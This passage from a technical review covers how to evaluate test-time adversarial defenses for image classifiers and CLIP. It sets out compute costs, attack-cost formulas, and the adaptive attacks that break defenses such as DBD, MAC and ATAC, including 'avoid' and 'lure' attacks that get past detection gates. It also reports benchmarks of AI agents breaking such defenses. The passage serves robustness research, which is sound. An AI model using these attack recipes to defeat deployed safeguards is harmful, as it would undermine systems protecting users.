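| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | Ten runs of up to ten denoising steps | 176× |
| Purifier by Mao and colleagues | 40 gradient steps on several views | 407× |
| Purifier by Shi and colleagues | 55 gradient steps on two views each | 518× |

Five of these defenses had a robust static model. They ran 2 to 407 times slower than that model and gained no robustness.

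The number of passes through the network explains some of the slowdowns but not all. Hedge Defense makes 21 forward and 20 backward passes, which fits its 46× slowdown if a backward pass takes slightly longer than a forward one. Closed-loop control makes only nine passes, so most of its 59× slowdown must come from something else, perhaps the reconstructions at each layer or slow code.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* gives running times for CLIP on one RTX 4090 GPU. The paper's defense, CSR, checks whether an image looks attacked and corrects it only if it does. TTC is the counterattack by Xing and colleagues, TTE averages predictions over transformed copies of the image, and R-TPT adjusts the text descriptions for each image.

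| Defense | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked image, relative to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 ms | 3.37 ms | 1× |
| TTE | 5.43 ms | 5.41 ms | 1.6× |
| CSR | 4.16 ms | 26.18 ms | 7.8× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 32.39 ms | 32.44 ms | 9.6× |
| TTC | 33.24 ms | 35.13 ms | 10× |
| R-TPT | 176.45 ms | 176.20 ms | 52× |
| Hedge Defense | 184.43 ms | 189.34 ms | 56× |

The paper's average time for CSR, 15.17 ms, assumes that half of all images are attacked. If most images were clean, the average would be close to 4 ms, but an attacker could make it six times as long by sending images that trigger the correction, even if CSR then classified them correctly.

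Even the 4.16 ms for a clean image may understate the time CSR would take on a busy server. CSR has to run the image encoder at least twice, on the image and on a blurred copy, yet the time rises by only a quarter, probably because the GPU had spare capacity and processed both at once. Without that spare capacity, the second pass could come much closer to doubling the time.

On an RTX A6000, Su and Balogh measured running times for 1,000 images of 3.63 seconds for undefended CLIP, 18.41 for their own defense ATAC, 20.67 for TTC and 916.33 for R-TPT. R-TPT was therefore 44 times slower than TTC in their test, but only five times slower in the CSR paper. The two papers used different CLIP models and hardware, and perhaps different settings for the defenses. Because running times from different papers can't be compared, papers should also report passes per image.

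### What an attack costs

The number of network passes that a gradient attack needs for one image is

$$C = S \times R \times K \times P .$$

$S$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the number of restarts (including separate runs for different target classes), and $K$ is the number of random samples per step. $P$ is the number of passes per defended query, where a defended query is one run of the defended system together with its gradient.

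Hedge Defense perturbs the image by $N$ gradient steps before classifying it. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, and classifying the result takes one more forward pass. If the attack uses the identity as the approximate backward pass through these steps, computing its gradient takes one more backward pass. The total is $P = 2N + 2$ passes, which is 12 for the five-step copy that Croce and colleagues attacked and 42 for the full 20-step defense.

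| System under attack | Steps | Restarts | Samples | Passes per query | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 50 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| Hedge Defense, 5 inner steps | 50 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Hedge Defense, 20 inner steps | 50 | 5 | 4 | 42 | 42,000 |

At one millisecond per pass, attacking 1,000 images would take about eight minutes on the static model, 3.3 hours on the five-step copy and 11.7 hours on the full defense.

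Query attacks don't need a backward pass to compute the attack gradient, but they need many more queries. RayS with 10,000 queries would take 410,000 passes per image against the full Hedge Defense, almost ten times as many as the gradient attack. Computing exact gradients also raises $P$, because the attacker has to backpropagate through every inner step.

The static and defended models each need a long enough attack, so the two attacks should not be held to the same total number of passes. A full attack on the static model takes 500 passes, but that many passes would compute only 12 gradients of the full Hedge Defense, enough for three steps of four samples each. If the totals were equal, almost any slow defense would look robust.

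### Cheaper evaluations and their risks

Attacking the five-step copy instead of the full Hedge Defense reduces computation by a factor of 3.5, but the attack may miss weak points that only the full defense has. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by attacking the full defense on perhaps 50 of the images where the first attack failed. If many of these new attacks succeed, the attack on the copy was too weak.

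Using fewer images is the safest way to reduce computation, because it adds sampling error without making the attack weaker. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, that is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 6.3 points for 64. When the defended and static models are tested on the same images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is usually smaller. If $b$ is the number of images that only the defended model classifies correctly, and $c$ is the number that only the static model does, the difference is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With 1,000 images, $b=30$ and $c=40$, the defended model's accuracy is one point lower, with a standard error of about 0.8 points.

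Evaluators can also run an attack that needs little compute first, then run the more demanding one only on the images that the first failed to turn into errors. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, perturbations transferred from the static model fooled Hedge Defense on about a third of the images. Skipping those images in the second attack doesn't affect the result for a deterministic defense. With a randomised defense, some images will be skipped because of a chance error, so evaluators need to retest the final images.

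Cutting attack steps is riskier than cutting test images. Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks on ATAC take only ten steps from a single random start. ATAC encodes the image and five transformed copies, so each step needs about 12 passes and the whole attack about 120, a hundredth of the number needed for the attack on the five-step Hedge Defense. The stronger of their two attacks reduced ATAC's average accuracy over six datasets to 7.21%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. Sampling error on that many images is tolerable, but an attack this short may well have missed some adversarial images.

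### Convergence curves

A convergence curve plots robust accuracy against the attack's compute. The evaluator keeps doubling the compute until accuracy stops falling. If the evaluator stops sooner, the last value overestimates the defense's robustness.

AID-Purifier's accuracy on SVHN fell from 29.1% to 25.0% under a longer attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts. If the purifier takes ten inner steps on SVHN, as it does on CIFAR-10, that attack needed roughly 220,000 passes per image. Nobody has run an even longer attack to find where the accuracy would settle.

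If an attack's schedule depends on the total number of iterations, each point on the curve needs a separate run. APGD, for example, sets its checkpoints as fractions of that total, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a complete 100-step run. Square Attack shrinks its squares on a similar schedule.

A careful evaluator also varies steps, restarts and samples separately, because the result depends on which one increases. Suppose each random restart has only a 1% chance of breaking the defense on certain images. About 90% of those images would remain unbroken after ten restarts, but only 37% after 100. Going from five restarts to ten would barely change the measured accuracy, so the curve would look flat even though many more restarts would break most of these images. Extra restarts don't help if the gradient is too noisy, nor do extra samples if the backward pass is wrong.

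A flat curve of accuracy against attack compute shows only that more compute no longer improves that kind of attack. BPDA levelled off on the purifier by Yoon and colleagues, but the purifier's accuracy then fell by more than half under exact gradients. It makes sense to try several different attacks first, then draw the curve for the strongest.

### Making attacks expensive

Some researchers see slower attacks as an advantage of a defense. Su and Balogh's stronger adaptive attack took about 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds against TTC, and they call the longer time "an additional benefit" in worst-case scenarios. Croce and colleagues also say this could be a benefit, provided that the attacker's computation increases more than the defender's.

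That condition is hard to meet. If a defender doubles the inner steps, each classification takes about twice as much computation, and so does each attack step. The attack therefore still takes about $S \times R \times K$ times as much computation as a single classification.

The defense also has to run more often than the attack. An attacker computes each adversarial image once and can then submit it many times, while the defender runs the defense on every query, including the harmless ones. Hedge Defense adds 40 passes to each classification, so an attack of 12,000 passes takes as much computation as defending 300 images, and the 42,000-pass version takes as much as defending 1,050. A service that classifies a million images a day would use far more computation on the defense than most attackers would need to break it.

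Slow defenses hinder evaluators more than attackers. An evaluator has to run several attacks on hundreds of images and plot a convergence curve, while an attacker may need only one image. A slow defense's published robust accuracy can therefore stay high because no one has run the computation needed to test it properly.

At 0.65 seconds per image, the attack is fast enough for one GPU to attack about 5,500 images an hour. The difference in running time from the TTC attack may also be due more to the code than to the defenses. Taken literally, the published pseudocode for the TTC attack takes an average across 40 noisy copies of the image at every step, so that attack would need more network passes even though it runs faster.

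Randomness is a more promising way to increase the attacker's computation, because the defender uses one draw while the attacker uses $K$. Noise that makes the useful part of the gradient ten times smaller raises $K$ about a hundredfold without adding to the defender's computation. However, momentum and small steps offset part of this increase, and strong noise lowers clean accuracy.

The amount of compute an attack needs could still offer some protection when the attacker has to respond in real time, such as when altering a live video feed. A claim that a defense is robust for this reason should state the attacker's compute limit, and it will weaken as hardware and attack methods improve. For example, Lee and Kim's surrogate for DiffPure removed most of the computation needed for a gradient and also made the attack stronger.

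### Comparison at equal inference cost

Most papers compare a defended model with the same static model without the defense, which shows whether the defense helps at all. Someone choosing a model on a fixed computing budget needs to know whether the defended model beats the best static model that takes as much compute to run.

A larger static network can be more robust than a small network with a test-time defense, and use less computation. Hedge Defense multiplied the inference computation of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small ResNet-18 by roughly 46, but robust accuracy was 45.2% with the defense and 45.0% without it. The larger static network by Carmon and colleagues needs only about nine times the arithmetic of a ResNet-18 and had 59.2% robust accuracy. Its training also used extra data, so size doesn't explain the whole gain, but the extra data don't increase the computation needed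 at inference.

A larger CLIP model alone doesn't help, because attacks defeat undefended CLIP at every size. The static alternative to a test-time defense is a larger CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* includes results for one such model, FARE, that allow a rough comparison with R-TPT. The larger FARE encoder has about 3.5 times the parameters of the encoder used with R-TPT and splits each image into 1.3 times as many patches, so it needs roughly 4.6 times the arithmetic. R-TPT multiplied running time by 52. The attack was mild, with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255.

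| Group of datasets | R-TPT, clean | R-TPT, attacked | Larger FARE, clean | Larger FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 78.5% | 68.5% | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| Fine-grained classes | 76.7% | 57.9% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| Scenes | 41.7% | 31.0% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Specialised images | 38.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.4% |

The static model is at least as accurate as R-TPT under attack and uses about a tenth of the computation, but it is less accurate on clean images, by as much as 13 points on fine-grained classes. A defender who mostly sees clean images might still prefer R-TPT if its robust accuracy remains high under stronger attacks.

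An ensemble of static models is another good comparison for a defense that averages over many runs. The ensemble also combines many predictions, and an attacker can compute exact gradients through all of its models. If the ensemble does as well as the defense with the same amount of computation, the defense's gain probably comes from averaging.

Fine-tuning also takes compute, but the defender only does it once. If it takes 100 GPU-hours, R-TPT, which adds about 173 ms per image, would use as much GPU time after 2.1 million images. CSR adds 0.8 ms to a clean image, so it would take about 450 million clean images. A test-time defense can therefore use less compute in total for a small or short-lived service.

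### The cost in human effort

Computation was rarely the main obstacle to breaking image defenses. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best approach to most of them was for a person to write attack code and run it. The algorithms needed little computation, but someone had to understand each defense and get its code to work.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break adversarial defenses. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 real implementations of defenses from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Much of the difficulty was getting old code to run. They had selected 211 papers with public code, but most of the implementations still would not run after a few hours of work.

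An agent receives the defense's code, a working forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of those images. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half of its clean value. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages, and the best agent in their first round of tests, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 real defenses:

| Stage | Defenses completed |
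|---|---|
| Run the defense on image tensors | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

Running an agent on all 75 defenses took 24 to 56 hours on one GPU, and the model fees were only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Most of the agents' failures happened before an attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have. When a defense masked its gradients, the agents never found the right fix.

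In the latest published results, also from 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the simplified defenses, the two models broke 79% and 75%, respectively. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably do better.

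The success rule, which requires an attack to halve clean accuracy, is both too strict and too lenient for judging a defense's claim. The 2022 attack on Hedge Defense removed the defense's apparent gain but left 61% accuracy on the strongest network, so the benchmark would count it as a failure. An agent can also succeed by halving accuracy while missing many adversarial images. Some defenses in the set use adversarial training, which may keep their true robust accuracy above half of the clean value, so a perfect score may be impossible.

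Agents can now also invent attack algorithms, at least against language models. The algorithms in *Claudini* (2026) beat more than 30 published methods under a fixed compute budget, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating defenses. For an image defense, a few dollars of agent time before publication costs little compared with the GPU time for a full convergence curve, and a successful attack would make the curve unnecessary.

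## Test-time defenses for CLIP and what their attackers are assumed to know

Anyone can download CLIP's weights and compute adversarial images for it. Many papers that propose a test-time defense for CLIP test it only on such images, assuming that the attacker knows the weights but not the defense. Accuracy can be much lower when the attacker also knows the defense. One defense had 99.4% accuracy when the attack targeted plain CLIP and 1.29% when it targeted the defended system.

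### Why these defenses multiplied

The main alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, which takes a lot of compute and lowers clean accuracy, especially on tasks unlike the fine-tuning data. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet with TeCoA lowers clean accuracy from 63.9% to 56.3% on ImageNet itself, and from 84.8% to 30.6% on Food101, a set of food photographs. The average over 16 datasets falls from 63.6% to 43.6%, or to 50.1% with the newer method FARE. This is a serious drawback because people use CLIP largely for its ability to handle new tasks without training.

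Adversarial prompt tuning is a lighter option that leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns better class descriptions from adversarial images. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a training time of under 23 minutes for one such method, APT. But APT needs labelled images from every new task, and it averaged only 22.0% robust accuracy over ten datasets at a budget of 4/255.

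Test-time defenses need no labels and leave the model's weights unchanged, and some barely reduce accuracy on clean images. CSR, the defense from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, lowers it by only 0.7 points on average.

### Where the defenses intervene

Some defenses change the input. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) averages CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image. CSR blurs the incoming image $x'$ to get $x'_{\text{low}}$ and compares the two embeddings. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CLIP classifies the image as it is. Otherwise CSR looks for a correction $\gamma$ of up to 4/255 per pixel that increases

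$$\cos\big(v(x'+\gamma),\, v(x'_{\text{low}})\big) - \cos\big(v(x'+\gamma),\, v(x')\big).$$

CSR takes three sign steps that pull the embedding towards that of the blurred image and away from its starting point, then keeps the best result. The reasoning is that adversarial perturbations rely on fine detail, which blurring removes. However, blurring also removes detail that CLIP needs. Blurring alone gave 34.5% accuracy under attack over 16 datasets, compared with 58.1% for CSR.

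Test-time prompt tuning changes the class descriptions separately for each image. TAPT and R-TPT both do this by gradient descent on the entropy of CLIP's predictions, which makes them more confident. R-TPT does this for many augmented views of the image, then averages the views' predictions, giving less weight to views that look unreliable.

The tuning seems to contribute little to R-TPT's robustness. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested the method's parts separately on eight datasets with a large CLIP model. Accuracy under attack was 55.09% with a plain average over the views, 61.55% with the weighted average and 61.92% with the complete method. An adaptive attacker could therefore start by ignoring the tuning and running PGD on the weighted average, with fresh random views at every step.

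A third group of defenses corrects the image's embedding. CLIPure takes gradient steps on it, as described earlier. AOM, by Tong and colleagues, averages the embeddings of several noisy copies and moves the original embedding towards that average, or past it. DBD, the defense by Liu and colleagues, does something similar with 31 transformed copies, made by cropping, compression, added noise and blurring. It keeps the 16 copies with the most confident predictions and averages their embeddings to get $\bar v$. If the copies have all moved in much the same direction from the original embedding $v$, DBD treats the image as adversarial and classifies

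$$\hat v = v + 2.5\,(\bar v - v).$$

Otherwise it classifies $\bar v$.

### The attacker who does not know

The attackers in *FPT-Noise* know CLIP's weights but not the defense. Malik and colleagues likewise assume that attackers "rely on publicly available pretrained models and are unaware of the deployed defense". They note that the evaluations of R-TPT, AOM and TTC (the counterattack by Xing and colleagues) make the same assumption.

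The table also includes MAC, from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026), and a detector by Malik and colleagues that applies AOM only to images whose embeddings move a lot under strong noise. The datasets, budgets and CLIP models differ across rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Defense | Published | Attacker in the main tests | Test | Accuracy in the main tests | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
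|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | ICLR 2025 | Knows the defense, but has faulty gradients | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure-Diff | ICLR 2025 | Knows the defense, but has faulty gradients | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| FPT-Noise | 2025 | Knows only CLIP | 16 datasets, 1/255 | 56.86% | Not reported |
| CSR | ICML 2026 | Not stated | 16 datasets, 1/255 | 58.1% | Not reported |
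| AOM with detector | 2026 | Knows only CLIP | 8 datasets, 4/255 | 72.6% | Not reported |
| MAC | 2026 | Knows only CLIP | 10 datasets, 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| DBD, ResNet-50 | ICLR 2026 | Knows only CLIP | Caltech101, 1/255 | 98.7% | 50.79% |
| DBD, ViT-B/16 | ICLR 2026 | Knows only CLIP | Caltech101, 4/255 | 99.4% | 1.29% |

The adaptive results for CLIPure come from Wesego and Rooshenas, and those for MAC and DBD from the papers that proposed them.

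Malik and colleagues argue that the assumption suits their method because the strong noise serves only to detect attacks, while the underlying defense works on the original image. But an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it. They also report results for an attack called EOT-PGD. If it follows their stated protocol, it targets plain CLIP and doesn't average over any of the defense's randomness, so it isn't adaptive despite its name.

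### What the adaptive attack did to DBD

Liu and colleagues ran PGD on the complete DBD pipeline and averaged the gradients over several random runs. In the backward pass, they treated steps such as compression as the identity. The ResNet-50 version kept about half its accuracy, but the attack on it used only 10 steps and a quarter of the budget used for ViT-B/16, which was attacked for 100 steps. It is unclear how much of the 50.79% reflects real robustness.

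DBD's own formula suggests why it fails so badly. For the correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$, let $m(v) = v \cdot (t_y - t_j)$ be the margin, where $t_y$ and $t_j$ are the embeddings of the two descriptions, scaled to length 1. CLIP prefers the correct class when the margin is positive. The margin is linear in $v$, so

$$m(\hat v) = 2.5\, m(\bar v) - 1.5\, m(v).$$

The original embedding enters with a negative weight. An attack on plain CLIP makes $m(v)$ strongly negative, which helps DBD. An attacker who knows the formula can do the opposite:

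| Attack | Margin of the image | Average margin of the copies | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On plain CLIP | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| On DBD | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.025 |

These numbers are only illustrative. In the first row, CLIP and the average of the copies both get the image wrong, but DBD gets it right. In the second row, CLIP and the average are right, but DBD is wrong.

The measurements fit this account. Plain CLIP classified 81.05% of the adaptive images correctly, so on at least 79% of them CLIP was right and DBD was wrong. The attacker aimed to fool DBD, and the attack exploited weak points that CLIP doesn't have. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the attack overfitted to the defense.

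They also argue that such attacks remain detectable, because about 81% of the adaptive images still exceeded DBD's threshold for treating an image as adversarial. However, the attack did not try to lower that score. DBD also applies the 2.5-fold correction to the images it flags instead of rejecting them, and by the arithmetic above, the attacker exploits that correction.

AOM uses the same formula with a smaller factor. In Malik and colleagues' tests, raising the factor from 1.0 to 1.4 increased AOM's accuracy under attack from 58.9% to 73.9%. Any factor above 1 gives the original embedding a negative weight, so part of that gain may also disappear under an attack designed against AOM.

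### What the adaptive attack did to MAC

MAC makes a second view of the image by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling it, and sometimes also blurring it, recolouring it or adding noise. It then perturbs each view, including the original, to move its embedding away from the starting point. It perturbs a view more strongly if its embedding looks unstable. Finally, it averages the two views' class scores.

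The adaptive attack by Kim and Um runs this pipeline forward at each of its 100 steps and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. They also tested other defenses with this attack and with several attacks computed on plain CLIP. One of these, DI²-FGSM, randomly resizes the image at about half its steps, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions and transfers better. MTA is another defense that combines many augmented views.

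| Average over ten datasets, 4/255 | PGD on CLIP | AutoAttack on CLIP | DI²-FGSM on CLIP | Attack on MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 29.8% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 43.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 47.4% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

Random resizing alone cut MAC's accuracy by more than half, to within four points of its accuracy under the adaptive attack. It also reduced MAC's lead over R-TPT from 7.7 points to 0.5. An attacker can therefore cause most of this accuracy loss without knowing anything about MAC, so keeping MAC secret offers little protection.

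The last column, where R-TPT is well ahead of MAC, isn't a fair comparison because the attack targeted MAC and was only transferred to R-TPT. A fair ranking would need a separate adaptive attack on each defense.

MAC's 17.5% accuracy could also fall further under a stronger attack, because each attack step used only one random copy. If the attack also treated the rotation and shift as the identity when computing gradients, the copy's gradients were misaligned with the original image, by up to nine pixels for a 4% shift of a 224-pixel image. An attacker can instead differentiate exactly through both operations. MAC depends heavily on its geometric changes, since its accuracy under ordinary PGD falls from 45.2% to 6.0% without them.

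### The case for an uninformed attacker

Liu and colleagues argue that their threat model matches real deployments, where the weights of a model like CLIP are public but the company using it keeps its defense private. An outsider may not even know the defense exists.

Some attacks do work this way. M-Attack computes perturbations on several public models and then uses them against systems whose internals the attacker can't see. On the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced captioning accuracy to 18.0%, and adding CSR raised it to 57.0%. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the largest in the table of defenses. A defense like this could be useful against adversarial images already in circulation, or against attackers who won't put much effort into any one system.

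### The case against

These defenses aren't secret keys in the sense explained earlier, because the papers describe them in full, often with public code, and a company can't easily replace a defense.

An attacker also doesn't need to know which defense is running. Given a list of $m$ likely defenses $D_1, \dots, D_m$, with plain CLIP as one of them, the attacker can look for a perturbation that works against all of them:

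$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{r}\, L\big(f(D_j(x+\delta;\, r)),\, y\big).$$

For MAC even this is unnecessary, because the images that Kim and Um aimed at MAC also reduced plain CLIP's accuracy to 0.0%. With DBD, it is harder to fool both plain CLIP and the corrected embedding with the same image. This requires $m(v)$ to be negative and $m(\bar v)$ to be below $0.6\,m(v)$, so the perturbation has to stay fairly effective after the transformations.

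Query attacks such as Square Attack and RayS need no knowledge of the defense, so anyone who can submit images can try them. Liu and colleagues report an average of 65.1% for DBD under Square Attack on six datasets, but their threat model assumes the attacker computes perturbations on plain CLIP. If that applies to this test, the result is little evidence of how DBD performs against an attacker who queries DBD itself.

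The assumption also makes comparisons with adversarial fine-tuning unfair. A fine-tuned model is static, so a white-box attacker knows the whole system. When a table lists the result of this attack next to a transfer result for a test-time defense, the fine-tuned model has faced the harder test.

Sometimes both tests seem to be easy. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, ten steps of PGD at 1/255 lower TeCoA's average accuracy only from 39.8% to 38.8% on the smaller ViT-B/32. In *FPT-Noise*, an attack with the same budget and number of steps lowers it from 40.42% to 26.38% on the same 16 datasets and CLIP architecture. The papers' different fine-tuning data is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* probably computed its perturbations on the original CLIP and transferred them to the fine-tuned models. If so, its FARE results are also too high, including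 those compared with R-TPT in the previous section.

### What such a result can claim

A test with an uninformed attacker measures how well perturbations computed on CLIP transfer to the defended system. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, often a very loose one. Papers would be clearer if they called it "accuracy under transfer from CLIP" and stated the CLIP model, the attack, its loss and the budget.

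Testing even this narrower claim requires strong attacks. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong class are useful in addition to DI²-FGSM. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR's accuracy was 60.1% when APGD pushed the image's embedding away from the correct description, but 45.0% when APGD aimed for a chosen wrong class.

Kim and Um set a good example by reporting MAC's adaptive result in their main text, next to the more favorable ones. Liu and colleagues also deserve credit for testing the full DBD pipeline and publishing a result of 1.29%, although it covers only one dataset and appears in an appendix, not in the abstract. Su and Balogh were similarly open about the damage their adaptive attacks did to ATAC.

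## Attacking CLIP defenses that decide when to intervene

Many test-time defenses for CLIP include a gate, which computes a score for each image and lets the defense intervene only if that score looks typical of an attacked image. This spares clean images a correction that would often harm them, but an attacker can either keep the score typical of a clean image and fool plain CLIP, or let the defense intervene and fool the corrected model. Attacks of these two kinds reduced the reported accuracy of one gated defense, ATAC, from 76.67% to 24.25% and 7.21%.

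### What a gate is for

Write $s(x')$ for the score of the incoming image, $u(x')$ for the embedding that CLIP classifies when the defense holds back, and $c(x')$ for the embedding after the intervention. A gate that triggers on high scores classifies

$$h(x') = \begin{cases} c(x') & \text{if } s(x') > s^* \\ u(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Defenses differ in the score they use to decide when to intervene. CSR compares the image with a blurred copy. *TTP* (2025) adds padding around the image and measures how the similarity shifts.

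Malik and colleagues tested TTC, the counterattack defense by Xing and colleagues, with and without its gate. On eight datasets with a large CLIP model, adding the gate raised accuracy on clean images from 21.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy on PGD images crafted against undefended CLIP fell slightly, from 70.9% to 69.7%. The gate therefore improves clean accuracy but not robustness, even against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

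### TTC: a gate on drift

Xing and colleagues add uniform random noise $n$ of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far the embedding drifts, relative to its length:

$$s(x') = \frac{\|v(x'+n) - v(x')\|}{\|v(x')\|}.$$

If the drift is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy image $x'+n$. If the drift is smaller, TTC starts from the same noise and takes two gradient steps to push the embedding as far as possible from $v(x')$, within a budget of 4/255. It then averages the perturbations from all steps, with a weight of about 87% on the last.

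The gate relies on what Xing and colleagues call "false stability", meaning that weak noise moves the embeddings of PGD images less than those of clean images. They argue that PGD moves an image in the direction to which the embedding is most sensitive, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has a tiny component in any single direction, whether the image is clean or attacked, so this argument doesn't explain the difference. The evidence for the gate comes from measurements of images made with ordinary attacks.

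Under ten steps of PGD on plain CLIP at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%. Clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Xing and colleagues also varied the threshold:

| Drift threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63% | 4.56% |
| 0.10 | 61.46% | 18.14% |
| 0.20 (default) | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| 0.30 | 54.18% | 43.89% |
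| 0.40 | 47.75% | 44.52% |

At a threshold of 0.05, the gate rarely triggers, and accuracy is close to the 3.86% that random noise achieves alone. An attacker who could push the drift above 0.2 without weakening the attack should get a similar result against the default setting.

On CIFAR-10, raising the gate's threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases accuracy under attack from 28.75% to 52.36%, so the default gate misses many attacked images even when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. *TTP* also reports that TTC's gate detects attacks poorly and generalises badly across datasets and CLIP models.

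### ATAC: a gate on direction

Su and Balogh make five transformed copies $x_1, \dots, x_5$ of the image: a horizontal flip and rotations by ±15° and ±30°. For each copy, ATAC computes the shift in the embedding, $d_i = v(x_i) - v(x')$, and then the average shift $\bar d$. Its score measures how well the shifts agree in direction:

$$s(x') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \cos(d_i, \bar d).$$

The idea is that transformations partly undo an attack, so the copies of an attacked image should all shift back in a similar direction, while those of a clean image should scatter. If the score exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with $v(x') + 7\bar d$. (The paper prints $d_i$ with the opposite sign, which would push the embedding away from the copies. That contradicts its description of the method, so it is probably a misprint.)

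The score separates clean images from PGD images almost perfectly in Su and Balogh's tests. The weak point is the correction. With $\bar v$ for the average embedding of the copies, the corrected embedding equals $7\bar v - 6v$, so the margin of the correct class over a rival is

$$m(\hat v) = 7\,m(\bar v) - 6\,m(v).$$

This is DBD's formula with a larger factor, so a smaller difference between the image and its copies is enough to cause an error. For example, if the margin is 0.05 on the image and averages 0.04 over the copies, the corrected margin is −0.02.

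Rotating a clean image can easily reduce its margin by that much. Su and Balogh found that clean accuracy is extremely low when the threshold is 0.7 or less, because the gate then triggers on many clean images. An attacker may therefore need to do little more than trigger the gate, since the correction itself will then cause the misclassification.

### Getting gradients past the gate

A gate can be written as a switch $G$ that is 0 when the defense holds back and 1 when it intervenes:

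$$h = u + G(s)\,(c - u).$$

The chain rule gives the derivative with respect to the image as

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x'} = (1-G)\frac{\partial u}{\partial x'} + G\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x'} + G'(s)\,(c-u)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x'} .$$

Only the last term contains information about how to change whether the defense intervenes. For a hard gate, $G'$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the attacker gets a gradient for the active branch but no information about how to reach the other one.

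Su and Balogh replace the switch with a steep sigmoid, $G(s) = \sigma(40\,(s - s^*))$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold. For ATAC's threshold of 0.85, it gives:

| Score $s$ | Hard gate | Sigmoid | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.0000008 | 0.00003 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | Threshold | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.71 |

The sigmoid has a useful slope only within about 0.1 of the threshold. At a score of 0.50, it is nearly as flat as the hard gate. Lowering the factor from 40 to 5 raises the slope at that score to 0.63, but the soft gate then behaves quite differently from the real one. An attacker can start with a gentle sigmoid and steepen it during the attack, or use BPDA with the sigmoid as the substitute. Adding the score itself to the loss also works, because its gradient doesn't vanish far from the threshold.

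Some defenses avoid hard gates. Kim and Um criticise TTC's gate because it can't adapt to how badly an attack has corrupted an image, and their defense, MAC, varies the strength of its intervention instead. MAC therefore has no flat on/off switch, but the attacker can still manipulate the measurement that sets the strength.

### Avoid or lure

Su and Balogh attack ATAC with two strategies. The *avoid* attack tries to fool plain CLIP while keeping the shifts scattered, so that the gate doesn't trigger:

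$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(v(x'),\, y\big) - \lambda\, s(x'), \qquad x' = x+\delta .$$

The *lure* attack tries to trigger the gate and defeat the correction:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\big(v(x') + 7\,\sigma(40\,(s(x') - 0.85))\,\bar d,\; y\big) + \lambda\, s(x').$$

Here $L$ is CLIP's classification loss on the given embedding, and $\lambda = 1$ is the weight of the score. TTC triggers on low scores, so the attacks on it reverse the sign of the score term. They also average the drift over 40 noise samples because TTC draws new noise for every image. ATAC's transformations are fixed, so its score doesn't need to be averaged.

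All the attacks took ten steps of 1/255 at a budget of 4/255:

| Dataset | ATAC, PGD on CLIP | ATAC, avoid | ATAC, lure | TTC, PGD on CLIP | TTC, avoid | TTC, lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
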